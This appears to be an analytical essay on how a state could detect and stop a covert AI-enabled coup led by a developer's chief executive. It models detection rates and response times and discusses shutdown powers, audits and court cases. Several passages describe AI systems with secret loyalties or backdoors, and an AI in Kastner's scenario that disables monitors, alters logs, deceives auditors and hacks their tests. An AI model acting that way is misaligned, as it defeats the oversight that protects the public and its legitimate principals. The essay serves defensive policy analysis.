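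Logs also fail for ordinary reasons, such as a software update, and a company would have good reason to complain if each failure led to a shutdown. As in banking, the first response should therefore be mild enough to use often. A harder problem is that people will be tempted to game any single measure. Falsifying logs, approvals and access records consistently takes more effort and more accomplices than falsifying one of them, but AI systems would reduce the number of accomplices needed, weakening this defence when it is most needed.

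### Who holds the switch

Some of this may become law in California. A panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended broader incident reports, mandatory independent checks and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The panel also wants the state to be able to cap the use of AI systems that design their own successors, which is directly relevant to how a loyalty passes from one generation of systems to the next. The shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong (Johnson, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026), so it too might not cover a company whose model is doing exactly what its chief executive wants.

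Audits are still voluntary. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that the criteria for officially approved auditors are not due until May 2027, and that new California laws usually take effect the following January.

Officials may abuse a shutdown power. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to plot a power grab, and a president could use false alarms to shut down every developer except a friendly one. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic showed how much a government can do with a letter that gives no specifics. Published triggers would leave less room for abuse than a general emergency power, particularly if a court had to confirm any long shutdown and the legislature received the same evidence as the executive.

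Splitting the evidence between state and federal authorities would also help, since a plotter would have to control both. That division is currently fragile. Moses writes that a federal litigation task force is targeting California's AI laws. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so a secrecy clause in a military contract might override the duty to report.

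## Estimating how long a state would take

Better alarms and faster officials would both improve a state's chances against a covert plot, and a small model helps to compare them. It needs three numbers:

- *h* is the detection rate, the chance per month that someone discovers the plot, given that nobody has yet.
- *D* is the window, the number of months before the plotters' position becomes irreversible.
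- *r* is the number of months from detection to effective action, which covers attribution, decision and execution.

If *h* stays constant, the chance that the plot is still secret after *t* months is exp(−*ht*). A discovery helps only if it comes at least *r* months before the window closes. The chance of stopping the plot is therefore

1 − exp(−*h*(*D* − *r*))

if *D* is greater than *r*, and zero otherwise.

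The rates here are invented, because nobody has measured them for a plot at an AI developer, but the channels of discovery are realistic. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes finding secret AI projects through whistleblowers, intelligence work, public research and financial records of hiring or chip rentals. Suppose staff would reveal the plot at 3% a month, government monitoring at 2%, outside researchers at 1% and financial traces at 0.5%. If the four channels work independently, their rates add up to *h* = 0.065 a month, and half of all plots would still be secret after almost 11 months.

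With a window of 12 months and a response that takes three, the state has a 44% chance of stopping the plot. The table shows what happens if it responds in about three days (*r* = 0.1) or doubles the detection rate instead:

| Window | Three-month response | Three-day response | Three-month response, detection rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 74% | 79% | 93% |
| 12 months | 44% | 54% | 69% |
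| 6 months | 18% | 32% | 32% |
| 4 months | 6% | 22% | 12% |
| 1 month | 0% | 6% | 0% |

For a 12-month plot, an almost immediate response adds 10 percentage points, and doubling the detection rate adds 25. Without better detection, even a state that acted instantly could not get above 54%, because nobody discovers the plot within the year in the remaining cases. Speed matters more when the window is short, and cutting *r* to zero helps more than doubling *h* whenever *r* is more than half of *D*.

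The US government took roughly three days to guarantee Silicon Valley Bank's deposits once the run had begun. That response is evidence about *r*, but it gives almost no information about *h*, because the depositors' withdrawals had already revealed that the bank was in trouble. If financial traces exposed AI plots at a rate of 20% a month instead of 0.5%, *h* would be 0.26, and a state that needed three months to respond would stop a 12-month plot 90% of the time. On these invented figures, the lack of a strong market signal reduces the state's chance of stopping a plot far more than a slow response does.

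### Rescuing a firm and restraining one

The financial rescues are too optimistic a guide even to *r*. AIG's directors disliked the loan's terms, but they wanted the money and accepted it the same evening. Officials already knew how to lend. If they were wrong, the state would lose money it might later recover, and any lawsuit would come after the rescue.

A chief executive who is plotting against the government wants it to stay away, and the company can hire lawyers, destroy records and ask a judge to suspend any order against it. Officials have to show who did what, and that it was deliberate. Arresting the chief executive may not be enough, since someone still has to find and replace the disloyal models, including any that government agencies use.

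The closest financial equivalent is a bank closure, which doesn't require the managers' consent. California closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday morning, relying on an undisputed overdraft and a law written for failing banks. So a state can restrain a firm within hours when the facts are clear and the procedure exists. For AI developers, the procedure is still mostly missing. In late November 2026, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* listed three recent California and federal proposals in this area, none of which had become law.

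The US government has nevertheless restrained an AI developer quickly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the June directive against two of its models to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed one model's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. The models had been out for only three days, so the government probably responded within that time.

Anthropic complied, though it objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Its later tests found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company had trained a new filter to block the technique. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a "fragile truce". This case gives good reason to think that officials can act in days on doubtful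 evidence, provided the company obeys.

Anthropic resisted more in its dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, paused the designation on 26 March (Axios, *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic*, 2026). Two weeks later, an appeals court in Washington refused to pause a related declaration (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). In August, Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful, but a Pentagon official then said it still applied (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*).

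If officials needed six months to restrain a developer that fought back, the chance of stopping a 12-month plot would fall to 32%. Six months may be too pessimistic, because the Pentagon faced no emergency and judges might move much faster if they saw evidence of a coup. The designation also had some effect before Lin paused it, since federal agencies were removing Anthropic's Claude models and business partners were reconsidering their contracts.

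Lin's ruling also shows how dependence on a company can weaken the case against it. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, and found this inconsistent with a genuine fear that the company was "a saboteur who would poison its software". Officials who suspected a real saboteur but still needed its models would have the same difficulty in court. Replacing the models also takes time. MeriTalk reported that the Defense Department was still moving away from Anthropic's systems when Lin made her August ruling.

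The quality of the first warning also affects *r*. Suppose half of all warnings come with documents that let officials act within three days, and the other half lead nowhere, like the complaints about Madoff. The useful detection rate is then 3.25% a month, and the chance of stopping a 12-month plot is 32%, compared with 54% if every warning came with such documents.

### How the detection rate might change

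The staff rate of 3% is probably too high for a small plot. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses nearly the same exponential model to estimate how long conspiracies can last. Grimes assumes that each conspirator has a small chance each year of exposing the secret, by accident or on purpose. He estimates that chance from three scandals that insiders eventually revealed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that left men with syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI.

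His estimates range from about 4 in a million to 2.5 in 10,000 per person per year. They are deliberately low because he counted nearly everyone who might have known, including all 30,000 NSA staff. Even at the highest estimate, it would take about 1,800 people to produce the example's rate of 3% a month. If only the 28 hair analysts in the FBI case had known, the chance would be about 0.4% per person per year, and it would take about 100. Five insiders with that chance would produce a rate of only 0.2% a month, which would cut the state's overall chance from 44% to 28%.

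Grimes counts only leaks by people who share the secret. In an AI company, a colleague outside the plot might notice a missing log or a strange training run. People may also be quicker to report a coup than a surveillance programme they believe to be legal. In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that it would backfire if a company told all its staff about a coup and asked them to keep quiet.

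There are also reasons to adjust in the other direction. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats, points out that organisations tend to underestimate insider activity because they never find the most capable insiders. It adds that AI could help human insiders escape detection. In the FBI case, the scientist Frederic Whitehurst spent years writing hundreds of letters to his superiors before the scandal broke. In this model, those years count towards *r*, because someone had already noticed the problem and tried to get the institution to act.

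Nor is the rate likely to stay constant. A growing plot may need more chips and accomplices, which would make it easier to detect. Or AI may gradually replace the staff who could have noticed it. A later paper by Grimes, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, handles such changes by adding up the rate over time. The same method gives these results for a 12-month plot whose detection rate averages 6.5% a month:

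| Detection rate over the year | Three-month response | Three-day response |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0% to 13% | 36% | 54% |
| Stays at 6.5% | 44% | 54% |
| Falls steadily from 13% to 0% | 52% | 54% |

A fast response matters most when the rate of discovery rises over the course of the plot, because many discoveries come near the end. When the rate falls, a state that doesn't find the plot early probably won't find it at all.

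The channels may also fail together. In Kastner's scenario for the AI Futures Project, the chief executive pretends to be investigating insider threats to get a few obedient employees to give him access he should not have. His AI can then disable monitors and alter logs across the company. Suppose plotters can silence every channel in half of all cases, while *h* is 0.13 in the other half. The average rate is unchanged, but the state's chance drops from 44% to 34%. Doubling the rate again raises it only to 45%, and no amount of extra monitoring through the same channels could raise it above 50%, so an additional alarm that the plotters can't reach would help more than extra monitoring.

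Davidson suggested to Filan that two companies could train their systems separately and have each company's AI check the other's for secret loyalties. The military could even let one company's system control a robot and give the other's the power to shut the robot down. Davidson also wants companies to separate the team that gives a model its goals from the team that tests it, so that nobody can teach the model to pass the tests.

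Giving auditors better access may help more than adding auditors. Lamerton and Roger reliably identified poisoned samples by monitoring the training data, but had far less success with the finished model. An outside body with the training data might therefore do much better than the 1% a month in the example, unless the plotters withheld some of the data.

Officials could use AI to search records, check evidence and prepare legal orders, which would raise *h* and lower *r*. Plotters would have AI too, so the gap between the two sides' tools matters more than how good the officials' tools are. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models secret nuclear programmes this way, with the chance of detection rising with the detectors' technological advantage. Its benchmark is the roughly 90% chance of detection that international nuclear inspectors aim for when a country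 diverts a significant amount of material. A state that needed three months to respond to a 12-month AI plot would need about four times the example's detection rate to have a 90% chance of stopping it.

*Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that early access to strong models could help defenders keep up. Its example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets selected organisations use Mythos to protect important computer systems. Such access works well against outside attackers but is awkward if the supplier is the suspect. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to work with official testers and significant computing power. If officials had to investigate Anthropic, they would need tools from elsewhere, and a rival's models would be adequate only if the rival had not fallen far behind.

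### Plots with an open final stage

Some plots would end in public, for instance with armed drones surrounding a parliament. Share prices would probably collapse and depositors might rush to their banks, so the state would get its market signals. These would come in time only if the final stage lasted long enough for the state to act.

Suppose a 12-month plot is carried out openly in its last week. A state that needs three months to act can't use that week, so its chance of stopping the plot remains 44%. A state that can act in three days has a 53% chance of stopping the plot while it is hidden, and if it fails, it can try again in the last week. If half of those second attempts succeed, its total chance is 77%. In this kind of plot, a quick response raises the chance of success by 33 percentage points instead of 10.

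Winning half of them may be optimistic. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, told Filan that soldiers in a military coup usually want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so the plotters try to convince them that the coup has already succeeded. The plotters may seize a radio station and announce that senior generals support them, or gather the commanders and declare that everyone present has agreed. A tenth of the army can win if the other soldiers don't know how many of their colleagues still support the government.

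Coups resemble bank runs in that people act on what they expect others to do. A government facing a coup would need an equivalent of a deposit guarantee, perhaps a broadcast by loyal commanders, before people concluded that it had lost. It might have only hours to act, rather than the weekend a bank regulator can have. Falling markets could help the plotters by making their victory look more likely.

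A broadcast would not persuade machines that obey the plotters. Davidson thinks a coup might succeed with 10% of military AI systems secretly loyal to the plotters if the others were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. The government would have to decide long before a crisis, without any market pressure, how these systems should behave in one.

Plotters may also never act openly. The chief executive in Kastner's scenario could probably use hidden backdoors in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons to stage a military coup, but he doesn't bother. Instead, he gradually replaces the president's advisers with people loyal to himself, while his AI times the public's discovery of his power to minimize outcry.

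### Published estimates of the window and the response

Kastner's scenario suggests a much shorter window than 12 months. The chief executive starts discussing the plan in July 2027, and by the end of August he has "an essentially winning position". If the window is one month, even a state that can act in three days has only a 6% chance in the example.

The technical obstacles Davidson describes imply a longer window. He told Filan that a company's general AI model would probably not control drones and robots directly. Instead, it would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems and make sure they all ultimately answered to the plotters. Contractors might notice flaws in the designs, and the armed forces already look for Chinese sabotage.

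If Kastner's plot became irreversible only when the AI spread through the armed forces in late 2028, the window would be about 15 months. At the example's constant detection rate, a three-month response would succeed 54% of the time. But by then Kastner's AI can deceive its auditors and hack their tests, so the detection rate could be close to zero. Davidson mentions that someone might find a loyalty five years after training by running a new test on a stored copy of the model. This would matter only if the plotters had neither taken power nor destroyed the copy by then.

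*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players, including former officials, faced an AI that had gone rogue in the most obvious way. They shut it down internationally but needed "a few months" to secure everything, and by then another very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. This rough figure is close to the example's three months, but it comes from one participant's memory of a game in which the players could see the danger from the start. Officials who suspected a secret loyalty would first have to establish that it existed.

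*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a more formal exercise at RAND, a research organisation. Participants played a committee of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. This kind of exercise can improve estimates of how officials interpret an emergency and decide what to do, but it can't measure how long they would take to discover a hidden one, because the attack had already happened when the exercise began.

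Officials could reduce *r* by preparing. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends comprehensive emergency protocols for AI systems that escape human control. Parts of such protocols would also be useful against human plotters. A government and a developer could learn something about *h* by having a few people plant a harmless loyalty in a test model, tell nobody else, and time how long the company's staff and auditors took to find it.
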